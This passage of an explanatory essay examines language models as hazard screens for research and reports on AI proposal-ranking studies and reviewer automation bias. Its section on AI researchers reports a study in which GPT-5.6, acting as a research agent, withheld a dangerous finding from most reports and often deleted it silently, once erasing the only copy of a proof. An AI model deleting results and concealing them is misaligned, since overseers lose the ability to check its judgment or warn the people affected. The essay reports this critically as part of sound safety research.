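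For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a difference of ten percentage points between two models could easily be luck, but models that are good at other tasks don't seem to be reliably good at this one.

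The human lead is less impressive than it looks, because Baig and colleagues had removed the pairs on which people were unsure or saw little difference, and a screening panel can't discard its hard cases. On a random pair from the original set, a second expert's opinion would have been almost as uninformative as the model's.

### Is the model following a rule?

Only parts of the bioRxiv screen are written rules, even though it scores papers against written criteria. The keyword search is a rule, since a paper either contains "ricin" or doesn't, and so is the cut-off at 3. Between these two steps, the model has to decide whether an abstract contains "clear contextual evidence" of a dangerous outcome. That phrase is a standard, and applying it takes judgment, whether a person or a model does it.

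A screening office needs to know if it could predict a language model's verdict from the written criteria, but it doesn't need to settle whether the model really has judgment. The evidence suggests that the office often couldn't predict the verdict. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points, though nothing in the instructions made order relevant.

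The models also disregarded an instruction in the TASTE study's written guidance, which told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggest that they relied on this criterion in 42% of cases. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

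Written criteria still helped Fable 5, which scored 46% with no guidance and 60% with the same guidance as the human researchers. Adding examples of past human preferences helped some models and hurt others, partly because the models learned crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Any institution that trains an automated screen on its panel's past decisions risks the same problem.

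Anyone can recompute one of Dawes's scores by hand and see which factor made the difference, but a language model's verdict depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. An institution can keep using one version of the model so that its screening stays consistent, but when the supplier retires that version, the verdicts may change even though nobody has amended the criteria. Conflicts of interest are also harder to spot. Outsiders could see the slant in Google's list of sensitive topics as soon as it leaked. If a company screened its own researchers' papers with its own model, it could publish the whole prompt and outsiders might still be unable to tell whether the verdicts were slanted.

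Dawes's findings suggest that it would be better for the model to answer only narrow questions whose answers are in the paper, such as whether the authors altered a live virus and whether they tested it in mammals. A fixed formula could then combine the answers. A reviewer who doubted a flag could check each answer against the text in a few minutes, and the authors could see what had triggered the flag. People would still have to choose the questions and weights without any outcomes to guide them, but everyone could debate the same few numbers.

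### When the researcher is an AI

A screen can examine only what somebody submits. AI agents now carry out research, and before any reviewer is involved, an agent that finds something dangerous has to decide whether to mention it. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what four models would do in that situation.

The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had discovered and verified a result that no human could find in a lifetime. The model had to write a progress report to an organisation, and this was the only message it could send. The researchers also told it that the reports often leaked to the military. The prompt listed one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics, without mentioning that any of them was dangerous. In one version, the main finding was a fast way to factor large numbers,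 which would break much of today's encryption.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it also deleted the finding without telling anyone. In one mathematics episode, it erased the only copy of the factoring proof and then reported only the routine results. The other three models (Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rarely deleted the finding, and always reported the deletion when they did.

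An agent that destroys a proof prevents anyone from checking whether it was right about the danger, or from warning the people whose encryption is about to fail. Some people would still admire a human scientist who did what GPT-5.6 did. Kezin and colleagues mention the physicist Leo Szilard, who filed a secret patent in 1934 so that knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction wouldn't spread, but Szilard still had his patent and could explain himself later. GPT-5.6 also treated the danger inconsistently, since in another report it disclosed the factoring result and recommended treating it as a top priority.

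The scenario pushed the models towards secrecy because their only reporting channel leaked, so the 93% figure may not apply to an agent that can report safely. The scenario was also fictional, and a model that suspected this might have behaved differently with a real discovery. Even so, an organisation that screened only its agents' reports could miss most of the findings it was looking for. If 100 such episodes went the same way, 7 reports would mention the finding, and in about 36 of the others the result might still be in the agent's files. In the remaining 57, reviewers would need a backup or a log of the agent's actions to learn that there had been a finding.

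A short written rule would help more here than in most screening. It could forbid agents from deleting results, specify whom they should notify through a secure channel, and require them to leave the method out of the first message. The agent would still have to recognise the danger, but it would no longer have to decide alone what to do.

### More research than anyone can read

Scientific output was growing quickly even before AI agents began contributing. Mark Hanson, Pablo Gómez Barreiro and colleagues calculated in *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024) that the number of papers added to the main indexes each year rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, much faster than the number of scientists. At that rate, output doubles in about 11 years. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled in the five years to 2025.

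Language models have probably sped this up. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi, Xinyu Yang and colleagues looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints and compared authors who had started using language models with those who had not. Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv. Detecting AI text is error-prone, and more ambitious authors may have been quicker to adopt the models, but the effect is large.

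Agents could increase the volume much further. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the cost of producing another hypothesis is approaching zero, so the laboratory time and money needed to test hypotheses become the scarce resources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a possible future in which thousands of AI scientists work together on a single problem. Both papers make arguments about the future and don't measure current output.

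If Tomašev and colleagues are right, the growth will be uneven. Drug trials will still need patients and take years, while fields that can check their results on a computer will advance much faster. This is awkward for screening because US biology policy and biosafety committees give computer-only work the least scrutiny.

Doubling the number of abstracts a language model reads doubles the cost, which is still very low. It is harder to double the number of experts who follow up its flags. Suppose a preprint server has enough expert time for ten flags a week and starts with five a week, the rate implied by the bioRxiv study. If submissions grow as fast as those at NeurIPS, the experts will reach their limit in a little over four years. After that, the server has to hire more experts or raise the score needed to flag a paper. Few papers in the bioRxiv study scored much above 3 on the nine dangerous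 outcomes, so raising the threshold would shorten the queue considerably. But without human validation of the scores, nobody knows whether a paper that scores 4 is any more dangerous than one that scores 3.

### The person who signs off

Institutions that worry about a model's mistakes usually promise that a person will make the final decision. How much this helps depends on whether that person would notice a mistake. Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

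Rare dangers are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has cleared 200 flagged preprints in a row is in a similar position to the people searching for rare tools, and can probably also just agree with a model's one-line explanation.

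The danger of perfunctory approval is greater for the papers the model passes. One person who spent a minute on each of the 500 or so weekly bioRxiv preprints would need more than eight hours to approve them all, and a minute is barely enough to read the abstract. The server could truthfully announce that a human had approved every paper, but it would be relying almost entirely on the model. It would do better to admit that nobody reads most of the papers and have an expert read a small random sample properly.

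Because real weapons are rare, airports insert fake images of them into the X-rays that screeners see. This keeps the screeners alert and lets the airport estimate how often they miss a weapon. An office that screens research could similarly add invented hazardous abstracts to those that the model and the reviewers read. It could then estimate its miss rate for hazards that someone had already thought of, which almost no research screening office can do at present. It would have to leave usable details out of the abstracts and store them securely.
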